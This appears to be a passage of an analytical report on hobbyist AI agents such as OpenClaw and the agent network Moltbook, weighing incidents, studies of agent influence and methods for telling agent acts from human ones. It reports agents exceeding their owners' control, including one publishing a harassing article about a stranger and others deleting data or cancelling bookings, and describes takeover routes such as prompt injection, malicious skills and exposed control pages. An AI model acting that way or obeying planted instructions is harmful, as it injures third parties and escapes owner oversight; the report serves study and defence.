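An owner can fail to supervise an agent or be unable to stop it. Either can happen without the other, and each has happened at least once in an ordinary hobbyist's setup. A rogue agent would need both failures together and for longer, with an owner as hands-off as Rathbun's and no more control than Yue had from the phone. These cases don't show that this has happened, but they do show that it wouldn't require a malicious owner or a model with plans of its own.

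### Cases that nobody reports

These stories became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, and *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes speakers discussing it on the main stage of a telecommunications conference in Barcelona about a week later. The post spread because an AI safety director had lost control of an AI, and the same deletion would have drawn little attention if it had happened to someone outside the field.

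Shambaugh says he was an unusually well-prepared victim. He had experimented with coding agents, followed OpenClaw's spread and recognised at once what had written the article. He also had time to spend hours on a reply that day. The AI Incident Database lists six reports of the case under *Incident 1373*. Four are his own posts, and another is the retraction notice from Ars Technica.

The database dates the gym incident to 30 April, but ABC News did not report it until 10 August. By then several AI companies had admitted that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Axios presented the gym story alongside those disclosures. Without them, the story might not have spread beyond a personal blog.

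There is also bias in the other direction, because stories about frighteningly capable agents attract attention, which can be worth money. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists rather than the owner. Andrew's employer sells AI and could benefit from such attention. Yue and Boyd had less to gain because their stories made them look careless, and Yue described making a "rookie mistake".

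These four cases show that such incidents happen, but they give almost no information about how often. If they were the only ones between late January and August, about seven months, and there were 300,000 loosely held agents throughout, the rate would be one incident per 525,000 months of agent use. If people publicise only one incident in a thousand, the rate would be one per 525 months of use, or about 570 incidents a month across all the agents. Nobody knows what share people publicise, the number of loosely held agents is uncertain by a factor of about fifty, and the four cases did not come from a systematic search.

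These cases also provide little evidence about neglected agents in particular. All four owners found out fairly soon. Yue was watching the chat, Andrew read the agent's message, the flood of texts arrived on Boyd's own phone, and Rathbun's owner heard about the reaction from the agent. None of them was at the fourth step of the supervision scale, where the owner reads nothing and so would have no incident to report.

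The agents that matter most to the neglect view are the least likely to appear in the news, so we would probably see few reports about them whether they are common or rare. A stranger would have to notice the harm, work out that an agent had caused it and care enough to write about it. Shambaugh could do all three because Rathbun's website identified it as an agent. The gym member whose place Andrew's agent cancelled probably saw the booking disappear and blamed the app.

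## Social networks for AI agents

Each of the incidents above involved an agent working for one owner. The social network Moltbook put agents with different owners in contact, so that something one agent wrote could end up in another's instructions. An agent might pick up a behavior from another agent there that neither owner had asked for. If this happened often, agents could drift out of their owners' control together, and no owner would be responsible for the result.

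### How an agent joined

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with the help of his own OpenClaw agent, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. The site opened on 28 January 2026 and closely resembles the discussion site Reddit. Members post in topic forums, called submolts, and comment and vote on each other's posts. Only agents were supposed to write. People could read the site but had no button for posting, although some soon found ways to post anyway.

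*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined the site. The agent's owner sent it a one-line message telling it to read and follow an instruction file on Moltbook's website. The agent saved the file as a skill, registered an account and sent its owner a link, and the owner confirmed the account by posting on Twitter. The file also included instructions to add a few lines to the agent's heartbeat to-do list. Under these, the agent was to fetch and follow a second file from Moltbook whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit, and to record the time of the visit in its memory. Willison pointed out that every member's agent was now fetching and following instructions from a website, so it was important that the website's owner stay honest and keep it secure.

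On a typical visit, the agent checked the feed and perhaps wrote a comment or a post. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that Moltbook cut the interval between visits to thirty minutes on 5 February. Anyone, including the owners, could read agents' posts on the site, but it didn't show the instructions behind them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, these probably ranged from "Post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy word for word. Agents could also send each other private messages.

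### From launch to late 2026

Moltbook's early claim of 1.5 million agents was unreliable, since a security researcher told Fortune (2026) that he had his own agent register a million. In June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July, from only 183,565 accounts.

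Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook, according to the Associated Press article *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta apparently valued the site as a registry of agents rather than for their conversations. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes an internal post by Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, praising a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

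Activity on Moltbook peaked in its second week. Comments then leveled off, while posts kept falling. Between early March and the end of July, agents published about 13,000 posts a day on average, less than a tenth of the February peak. Most accounts didn't stay long. Di Ciocco and colleagues found tens of thousands that were active for less than two weeks and only hundreds that lasted three months or more. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026, revised in October) counts over 4 million posts but only about 185,000 active agents, so few new agents seem to have joined after the summer.

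Moltbook had imitators within days, including AgentChan, MoltCities and MoltHub, each a parody of a different website for humans. New ones still appear. A machine-written digest from ClawBeat, *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), describes The Collectives, which launched in October and offers agents discussion boards much like Moltbook's.

### What the agents wrote about

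Early visitors got the impression that the agents mostly discussed their own minds. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied Moltbook's first three and a half days and found language about identity in 68 percent of distinct messages and the phrase "my human" in 9 percent of messages. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, sorted the titles of posts published up to 4 February into six themes, including identity and consciousness, tools, markets and security. The tone was mostly neutral.

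Over a longer period, the typical post was much duller. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from 27 January to 9 March. The "general" forum held 63 percent of them, and 64 percent of its posts were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. About two in five of all the posts were therefore token spam. Forum names were a poor guide to content, and the travel forum, for example, contained nothing about travel.

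*No Agent’s Land*, an essay about who commands such agents, reprints a study by the research firm 10a Labs. The study covers 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts, made from 28 January to 13 February. To identify what agents talked about, 10a Labs looked only at posts with more than fifty comments, about 2 percent of the total. Among these, the most common subject was how to keep memories from one session to the next, followed by complaints about the site's voting system.

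10a Labs also had a language model check every post for harm. It classed 18.3 percent as harmful:

| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative (for example, false authority or demands for obedience) | 29,449 | 12.9% |
| Toxic (insults and harassment) | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Malicious (for example, scams, password theft or destructive commands) | 3,378 | 1.5% |
| Harmful, but not sorted further | 513 | 0.2% |

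Most of the harmful posts were labelled as manipulation, which is the least reliable category. When people checked about 400 of the model's labels, they disagreed with it most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that the category may be too broad. The labels on malicious posts are more reliable because a security specialist reviewed those posts. One person could also be responsible for many of the harmful posts. Two accounts, probably run by the same operator, published 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. That is equal to about a sixth of all the harmful posts in the study.

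### How rarely agents answered one another

Most posts got no comments. Among those that did, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment typically arrived within 55 seconds, and in 86 percent of the discussions no comment received a reply. Authors returned to comment under their own posts in only 9 percent of discussions, compared with 30 to 40 percent on Reddit. When one agent commented on another's work, the other commented on its work in return 3.3 percent of the time. Holtz measured almost 20 percent in the first few days, when the site had only about 6,000 agents, though the two studies may have counted differently.

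Agents visited Moltbook more often after it shortened the heartbeat interval to thirty minutes, but a smaller share of posts received comments. The share fell from 90 percent in the week before the change to 32 percent in the week after, because the number of posts grew much faster than the number of comments. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that three-quarters of the accounts in their data never commented.

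Attention was very unequal. The top 1 percent of agents received 43.5 percent of all upvotes, and the five accounts with the highest reputation scores had published an average of ten posts each. At least one account, Shellraiser, got its votes by a trick, collecting 316,416 upvotes in the first days, more than the number of agents that could vote.

Garcia emphasises similarities with human communities, such as a few very popular posts among many ignored ones, and interest that fades over time. Holtz found similar patterns but notes that they aren't specific to human social networks, so they are weak evidence that agents were socialising.

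### How one agent could change another

An agent can read a post without being changed by it. For a post to have a lasting effect on an agent with a different owner, four things have to happen:

1. The second agent's heartbeat loads the post, which becomes part of the text the Gateway sends to the model.
2. The model treats the post as advice or as an instruction, rather than as something a stranger said.
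3. The agent writes the idea into a file that the Gateway will include again later, such as its memory, its to-do list or its personality file, or it installs a skill that the post recommends.
4. On a later heartbeat, perhaps while handling its owner's email, the model reads that line among its standing instructions and acts on it.

If an agent posts about an idea it has saved, other agents can save it too. As with a disease, the idea spreads only if each agent that saves it leads, on average, more than one other to do the same. Suppose that 200 agents read each such agent's posts. If one reader in 1,000 saves the idea, each agent passes it to 0.2 others on average, and it dies out. If one reader in 100 saves it, each agent passes it to two others, and it spreads until it runs out of agents. Moltbook could therefore look harmless for months, then change quickly if a new model or memory feature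 made agents more likely to save what they read.

The instructions that agents followed at launch did little to encourage saving information. The only thing the to-do list lines told them to store was the time of their last visit.

### Evidence that influence lasts

In *Moltbook*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposed a practical test for agents' posts. He asked whether the posts have effects elsewhere, rather than whether the agents mean them. For example, if agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether they stop using tools that day, including in their work for their owners.

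Alexander's best example involves two agents. AI-Noon reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times and wrote posts in the style of a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0 picked up the concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from AI-Noon and brought it up constantly in its own posts. Alexander found no other agent that had done anything similar. He suspected that the two had talked through a messaging app, built by Eudaemon_0's owner, that kept other agents' messages permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If he is right, the influence lasted only because an owner had built a tool that preserved the messages.

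His other cases are weaker:

- **Religions.** Agents founded several, and one agent urged others to join its faith in hundreds of comments. Two of the religions kept going longer than he expected, and he suspected human help, although the owner of one founder said that it happened "while I slept".
- **Useful advice.** One agent thanked another for a new way of working and said that it used to spend weeks debating designs. Alexander concluded that it had made this up, since no agent could have spent weeks on such a thing.
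- **A strike.** Three agents planned to stop using commercial models for 24 hours on 1 March. Alexander said that even a small strike would change his mind about how real Moltbook was, but he doubted that the agents could organise anything a month ahead.

He attributed many of these failures to the models of the time, which often failed at tasks that would take a person more than about four hours. Models have become considerably better at such tasks since February.

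### Evidence that influence fades

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, measured influence directly, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. They ran three main tests:

- They took agents with at least ten posts and compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second half. Most agents changed little, and those that did change went in different directions. They did not move towards the average of the site.
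- They checked whether agents wrote more like their popular posts and less like their unpopular ones after receiving votes. The result was about the same as when they shuffled the votes at random.
- They compared what an agent posted before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts were no closer to that post than to others the agent hadn't commented on.

They call this "interaction without influence". They also found that the most prominent agents changed from day to day, and that agents often invented answers when asked to name influential members.

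These tests are good evidence about the typical agent but could easily miss a few exceptions, since an average change of zero is compatible with one agent in a thousand changing a great deal. The tests also covered only what agents posted on Moltbook, so they couldn't detect an agent that kept posting as before but treated its owner's files differently.

The choice of agents matters too, because the third test needed agents with many posts before and after a comment, and many of the busiest accounts were probably simple scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the single most active account typically left 0.012 seconds between actions, far too little time for an agent to read a post and think about a reply. A script can't be influenced by what it reads, so including scripts would make the population look less impressionable than its real agents were. The voting test has a similar problem,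 because more than half of all posts received no upvotes, which left agents little feedback to learn from.

Even so, most accounts are active only briefly, which supports the same conclusion. An agent that stops visiting after a week has little time to pick anything up from the network. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 93 percent had become inactive by the time Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data in March.

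### The influence of the site itself

The agents ignored one another but responded to Moltbook's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes to them. When Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat file around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48 percent. General advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist that agents followed on each visit.

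Part of the fall in posts may be due to the site's general decline, and some of the other changes were limits that Moltbook could enforce whatever the agents did. Still, the pattern fits how these agents work. A post is one of many texts in a feed, but the agent receives the heartbeat file as a list of things to do, because its owner agreed to this when the agent joined.

This is the clearest case of many agents changing their behaviour without any of their owners deciding that they should. Schlicht's company, and later Meta, was still responsible for the result, because it decided what the file said. Whoever controls that one file can redirect thousands of loosely supervised agents at once, and so could an attacker who took over the site.

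### A rehearsal or a shallow feed

*No Agent's Land* takes the more alarming view, presenting Moltbook as the first observed population of agents whose obedience can be contested, so that owners no longer have the final say over what their agents do. But the 10a Labs study it builds on measured only what agents were exposed to. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure whether that exposure changed any agent's behaviour.

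The other view is that Moltbook was a shallow feed of generated text, and most measurements support this. The agents rarely replied, seldom stayed and, on average, did not change. Willison also found useful posts, such as a guide to controlling an Android phone remotely, but readers would have had to save them to benefit. However, the tests of influence date from Moltbook's first weeks, and nobody seems to have repeated them with newer models or looked for changes in the agents' files.

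That second check would be simple if the owners gave permission. Researchers could compare agents' personality and memory files from before they joined with the same files a month later, and look for lines that match posts on the site.

MJ Rathbun's file would be the most interesting to check, because its line "Don't stand down" may have come from a post on Moltbook. If it did, a stranger's agent helped cause the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and neither owner wrote the instruction. Even so, Rathbun's owner had chosen to let the agent answer strangers however it liked.

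## How to tell an agent's own act from a person's

What we can learn about neglected agents from MJ Rathbun's article depends on who decided to write it. If the owner ordered the attack, it is weak evidence of what agents do when nobody is watching. The same doubt applies to nearly everything that agents posted on Moltbook.

A post under an agent's name can come about in four ways:

- **Unprompted.** The heartbeat fires, and the model decides what to write with only general instructions to go on.
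- **In character.** The owner wrote a personality file and the post follows from it, but the owner never asked for the post.
- **On an order.** The owner tells the agent to write this post, and perhaps what to put in it.
- **By a person posing as the agent.** Somebody writes the text and publishes it through the agent's account.

Ordering and posing are both puppeteering. Neglect can only explain unprompted posts and posts in character.

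An agent's own acts are hard to tell from its owner's, partly because agents pick up their owners' habits without being told to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and found that an agent's posts were closer in meaning to its own owner's tweets than to a random owner's. The resemblance was weak, but it also showed up in agents with no public description of their character.

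### Posting under another agent's name

In Moltbook's first days, posing as an agent took little skill. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that a configuration mistake had left the site's database open. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, the web page contained a key to the database, which held the secret key each agent used to log in. Anyone who copied an agent's key could post as that agent. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could also edit existing posts, and told Fortune that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

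Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, found that several of the most shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that weren't on the site and may never have existed.

In late February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible. A correct answer can show at most that whoever posted had access to an AI model, not who told the model what to write.

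### Measuring the gaps between posts

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to tell posts an agent made on its own from posts a person prompted. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts it by hand at irregular times. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean.

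Take two invented accounts that each post six times in twenty hours:

| | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 4, 5, 4, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Account B | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 17 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.63 |

Account A's gaps differ from their mean of 4 hours by 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 2, so their average over the five gaps is 0.4, and the square root of that is 0.63. Dividing 0.63 by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of 0.16. Account B has the same mean, but its one long gap raises the coefficient to 1.63.

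Li counted accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. The 12 February version covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Of those, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six themes that had made headlines: consciousness, the crab religion Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages and the phrase "my human". Li could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

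That result is weaker than it sounds. Timing could classify only four of the six originators, three as irregular and one as ambiguous. Since only 15.3 percent of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The keyword search for originators was also crude, since "humans are" was enough to mark a post as hostile to humanity.

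### Regular people and irregular agents

A heartbeat determines when an agent wakes up, but the agent decides on each visit to Moltbook whether to post. The gaps between its posts can therefore be uneven, although the method assumes they are even. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient of variation is the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71, which is ambiguous. To score below 0.5, an agent has to post on more than three visits in four.

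Skipped visits alone can't raise an agent's score above 1.0, but a change of schedule can. Moltbook switched from four-hourly to half-hourly visits on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every thirty minutes for five days would score 1.12 and be classed as human-influenced, even though it had followed the site's schedule with no help from a person.

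Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. All but one were irregular, with a coefficient above 0.7, although many acted more than once a minute and were plainly automated. They worked in rapid bursts and then went quiet. Their calculation included comments, which Li left out because agents often write them in reaction to something, but posts can be reactions too. Scott Shambaugh plotted Rathbun's GitHub activity by time of day and concluded on The Shamblog that it mostly reflected the waking hours of the American users the agent was answering.

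Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook. Every twenty minutes, a scheduler prompted each agent to work through a seven-step list that the researchers had written. Li concedes that a puppeteer could schedule prompts in the same way.

Timing is more convincing when it links accounts. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents are unlikely to do that by chance. Li concludes that one person probably ran all four, but several operators remain possible because the accounts' comments were more varied than usual.

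### The shutdown

Li had no list of accounts that people were known to be steering, so the main check on the method came from an unplanned shutdown. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the open database and came back on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The site had reset every agent's key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular accounts have people behind them.

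The 36.9 percent matches the overall figure in Li's draft of 7 February, but the later version gives 54.8 percent, so the contrast should be smaller.

The shutdown may also have made the returning accounts look irregular, because an account that posted both before and after it has a gap of at least 68 hours in its record. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Without one, an agent that posted exactly every four hours, for two days before the shutdown and a week after it, would score about 1.7. Accounts that never returned, or first appeared afterwards, have no such gap, so the early returners would then look human-influenced mainly because they had returned.

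Even if Li did correct for this, the test may have measured how closely owners were following the site rather than whether they wrote their agents' posts. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, however it normally decided what to post, so the first to return would be those with the most attentive owners. An attentive owner might write the agent's posts, or might just notice that it had stopped working and fix it.

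Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li writes in one place that agents operated by people came back first, and in another that the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9 percent between 3 and 6 February because heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration". But the reset had applied to all of them.

The shutdown may be better evidence of neglect than of puppeteering. Li found 629 autonomous agents in the data up to 5 February, and 474 of them (75.4 percent) had not posted again by 10 February. Li suspects that many were experiments their owners had abandoned. Some may still have been running on home computers and failing to log in without anyone noticing. But most Moltbook accounts of every kind stopped posting within weeks, so this may not be specific to autonomous agents.

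### Two versions, five days apart

Li's draft of 7 February classified 26.5 percent of accounts as autonomous and 36.8 percent as human-influenced. In the version of 12 February, the autonomous share fell by more than a third and the human-influenced share rose by half. Li had added four or five days of data, raised the minimum from three posts to five and stopped counting comments. These changes are sensible, but a measure that shifts this much because of them can't give a precise figure for how many agents people were steering.

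The supporting evidence also changed between the draft and the later version. In the draft, irregular accounts were more likely to belong to Twitter users with no followers (28.5 percent of the most irregular accounts, against 18.3 percent of the most regular). Their posts also contained about twice as many signs of human influence, such as advertising. Li wrote that this agreement was strong evidence that the method was picking up something real. In the later version, neither link was statistically significant, and Li wrote that the signals measured different aspects of human involvement and that the validation had to rest on the shutdown. But the lack of agreement should count against the method, since Li had treated agreement as evidence for it.

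Li acknowledges much of this. The later version says that the work had no accounts of known authorship to check against, took less than three weeks, relied on AI tools for much of the processing, and may still contain errors. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a November paper on online markets, still borrows the method but treats regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior", which is about as much as regular timing can show.

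Other tests give very different answers. Luo and colleagues flagged an account as possibly human-controlled if it met at least three of four conditions: few posts at night, long silences, very uneven hourly activity, or nearly all posts at weekends. This flagged 8.8 percent of their agents, while Li's threshold flagged 20.1 percent of the same group. Luo's test defined night by US Eastern time, so an owner in Beijing who posted by hand all day would appear to be posting at night and could be mistaken for an autonomous agent.

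*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classified 66.1 percent of 174,458 agents as "puppets", mostly because they posted several times within seconds or repeated themselves. It treats machine-like speed as a sign of human control, whereas Li treats slower, less machine-like posting as the sign. Both use the term "human control", but the first method is meant to detect people running scripts, and Li's is meant to detect people typing prompts.

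*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such test can settle who was behind a single post, because a hidden instruction could have made the agent write the same thing at the same time. The paper allows a partial exception when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction. In that case the agent probably acted by itself, though a slow response would not settle the question either way.

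An observer can't be certain that an owner didn't order an agent's act, but some explanations are more likely than others. An owner could have ordered a post at 3 a.m. about an obscure software bug, but few owners would bother. Judging a single case means asking how plausible a hidden instruction is, as Shambaugh did with the article about himself.

### Who wrote the Rathbun article

After the owner came forward, Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he saw a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the article without its owner's instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an agent. The 75 percent covers both an agent acting out a combative character its owner wrote and an agent that had made its own personality file more combative. He did not give separate odds for these two cases.

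He lists many pieces of evidence for the agent. They look less uniform when sorted by which of the other two explanations they count against:

| Evidence | Against a person posing? | Against an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night | Yes | No |
| Research and articles of about 1,000 words, too fast for a person | Yes | No |
| Invented facts and a typical AI style, unlike the owner's rambling, misspelled message | Yes | No |
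| Straight apostrophes in the agent's posts, curly ones in the owner's | Yes | No |
| An apology, and no attacks on anybody else | A little | A little |
| The attack stayed online after the apology | No | A little |
| The agent's comment that its owner's guidance came only afterwards | A little | A little |
| The owner's denial | A little | A little |

The evidence against a person posing as the agent is strong. A person could not have typed for 59 hours, and the agent's account already had a blog and a history of code contributions. Shambaugh's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a person was posing therefore seems right, or even too high. One reason he did not go lower was Li's study, which he summarised as finding that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity, though he noted that this might include people who merely prompted their agents. Li's figure covers only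 accounts with at least five posts, and human-influenced accounts were under 10 percent of all the agents that posted.

The evidence that nobody ordered the attack is much weaker. An agent told to "write something about this guy" would have done the same research at the same speed, in the same style and with the same apostrophes. The 59 hours show that a program was running, but the owner could have sent it a message at any point in the eight hours before the attack went up. The agent's comment is unreliable because the agent also said it had deployed itself. The personality file the owner handed over largely matches one the agent had posted, but the owner could publish on the agent's blog and may have supplied both.

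The remaining evidence concerns motive. Shambaugh argues that nobody could have expected the article to attract so much attention, and that a troll would have attacked more people and wouldn't have apologised. But he also notes that the owner stayed anonymous, waited six days to come forward and had something to gain from the hype around OpenClaw.

A reader named Évelyne, commenting under his post, suggested a less calculating motive. The owner may have enjoyed playing a character through the agent, felt hurt when matplotlib rejected the character, and retaliated under the agent's name. Évelyne thought the article differed too much from the rest of the blog for the agent to have written it unaided.

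The odds of nearly four to one against an order therefore rest mostly on an anonymous person's word and on guesses about that person's motives. They are reasonable, since the owner's story fits the personality file and a hands-off owner is more common than an elaborate hoaxer, but two to one would be just as defensible. Whether the attack was ordered matters a great deal for judging the neglect view, because an order would remove its best-documented case. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters little, because an agent that harasses people on command is as worrying as one that does it unasked, and he is right as far as future victims are concerned.

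### Records that would settle it

Most of these questions can be answered from the session transcript on the owner's machine, which should contain the owner's messages, the heartbeat prompts and the agent's tool calls, in order. For Rathbun, the part between Shambaugh's refusal and the article would be enough. It would show whether the owner told the agent to write the article, gave a vague instruction such as "respond how you want", or sent nothing.

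A history of changes to the personality file, which Shambaugh never received, would show whether the agent was following the personality it was given or one it had rewritten. If the agent changed a line, the transcript should contain the command that did it. If a line appears without such a command, a person added it.

If a person posed as an agent, their post would appear on the website with no matching tool call in the agent's transcript. After the Moltbook flaw, an owner could have used this mismatch to show that somebody else had posted with a stolen key.

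But transcripts are ordinary files, and an owner can edit them. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to own Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post it on one of the agent's accounts, but this proves only that the person controls the account. The model providers could better confirm what happened, because they receive the full text of every call, including any order from the owner, and have no reason to protect an anonymous customer's story. Rathbun used several providers, though, so each would hold only part of the record, and the transcript is gone unless someone kept a copy of the deleted machine.

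Telling the two apart across a whole population of agents doesn't require reading private logs. Researchers could run a hundred agents on a site like Moltbook for two weeks, leaving half of them alone and prompting the other half by hand whenever they liked. Running Li's calculation on both groups would show how often it misclassifies agents. Li recommends this kind of experiment.

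## How outsiders take over personal agents

An agent's actions may also be the work of an intruder rather than the owner or the agent itself. An intruder gains whatever access the owner gave the agent. According to SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, this can include saved passwords, the computer's files, logged-in browser sessions and the ability to send messages in the owner's name. The heartbeat also helps an intruder, because it makes the agent carry out planted instructions on schedule.

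Outsiders have four main ways in:

| Way in | How it works | What the attacker gains | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interface | The attacker reaches the agent's control page over the internet and gets past the login, or finds none | The same control as the owner | Only by checking the logs |
| Flaw in the program | A mistake in the code lets an outsider skip a security check | Anything from a few secrets to the whole computer | Rarely |
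| Malicious skill | The owner installs an add-on written by a thief | Usually passwords and keys | Probably not, especially if the skill also does its advertised job |
| Prompt injection | The agent reads a stranger's text and obeys it | One action, or a standing instruction if the agent saves the text | Perhaps, if the action leaves a trace such as a sent message |

Owners rarely notice a takeover because the intruder works through the agent's own accounts. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* points out that this can let abuse blend into normal activity. An owner who reads only the agent's summaries is even less likely to notice, since the intruder can influence what they contain.

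### The dispute over network defaults

Censys and SecurityScorecard, which both scan the internet for OpenClaw, disagree about its default settings. Censys reports that the program accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, while SecurityScorecard reports that it accepts them over every network the machine is connected to, including the public internet.

Both describe real defaults, but for different kinds of installation. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the Gateway accepts only local connections on an ordinary computer but listens on all connections in a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A program in a container treats the container as its local machine, so with the stricter setting even the owner's browser on the same computer couldn't reach it. OpenClaw's guide to Docker, a popular container program, says its setup script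 chooses the wider setting for this reason. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), which checked the claims against OpenClaw's code from early February, concludes that SecurityScorecard mistook the container default for the general one.

Behind a home router, the container default normally opens an agent only to the home network. On a rented server with a public address, it can open the agent to the whole internet, and OpenClaw warns that an ordinary firewall rule may not cover a port that Docker has published. Most exposed agents are on rented servers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), a scan by the security company Hunt.io, found that 98.6 percent of 2,500 sampled addresses belonged to cloud or hosting companies.

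The same scan suggests that containers are only part of the explanation. About 47 percent of the exposed instances answered on OpenClaw's own port, as a container with default settings would. Another 49 percent answered on the two standard website ports, which usually means somebody put a web server in front of the agent. An unchanged default could therefore account for at most about half of the exposed instances. Owners, or hosting companies' ready-made templates, must have exposed the rest.

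Censys found that most of the exposed control pages it could reach still required a token, a long password that the program generates. OpenClaw now creates a token during setup and accepts connections from other machines only if a login is required. According to the code analysis, a stricter version of that check dates from 26 January, and earlier versions may have been laxer. SecurityScorecard's criticism is therefore fairest for old versions, which most of the exposed owners were running.

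### Flaws and owners who didn't update

On 29 January, OpenClaw's maintainers released a version that fixed three serious flaws. The worst let an attacker take control of an agent if its owner opened a malicious link. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates public disclosure to 3 February and explains that even agents that accepted only local connections were vulnerable, because the owner's browser made the connection.

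Many owners did not update promptly. The title of the control page shows roughly how old an installation is, because the program's name changed at about the time the patch came out. Hunt.io found one of the two older names on 91 percent of 17,470 pages in a scan published on 3 February, and SecurityScorecard found one on 78 percent of 23,505 pages in a scan published on 9 February.

Even so, the number of pages with old names rose from about 15,900 to 18,300, while pages with the new name rose from about 1,500 to 5,200. These figures suggest that the share improved mainly because new owners were installing the current version, while existing owners mostly didn't update theirs, though the two companies' scans may not cover the same machines. SecurityScorecard's own estimate of instances open to complete takeover was lower. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported an initial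 figure of 12,812, and a later update gave about 15,200.

Later in February the company Oasis Security found that visiting a website could be enough for the site to silently take over an agent on the visitor's computer. Digital Watch's *ClawJacked flaw let attackers hijack AI agents through the browser* reports that the maintainers released a fix within 24 hours. The code analysis had just covered 59 claims from outside audits, none of which worked against the version of 6 February, but an analysis of that kind covers only problems that somebody has already reported.

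In May, Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) described four more flaws, which the maintainers had patched by 23 April. Someone who already had code running in the agent's sandbox could combine them to read secrets outside it, gain the owner's level of control and leave a back door. The attacker would get that foothold through a malicious plugin or an injected prompt, so hiding the control page wouldn't have helped. Most owners probably had no sandbox, since OpenClaw leaves it off by default. On their machines, the same foothold would have given an attacker free access to their files even without these flaws.

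These flaws accumulate if the owner never updates the agent. The code analysis lists five that the maintainers fixed in January, and Oasis and Cyera report five more. An agent that its owner installed in mid-January and then forgot could have all ten, although some affect only certain setups, such as the Mac app.

### Malicious skills

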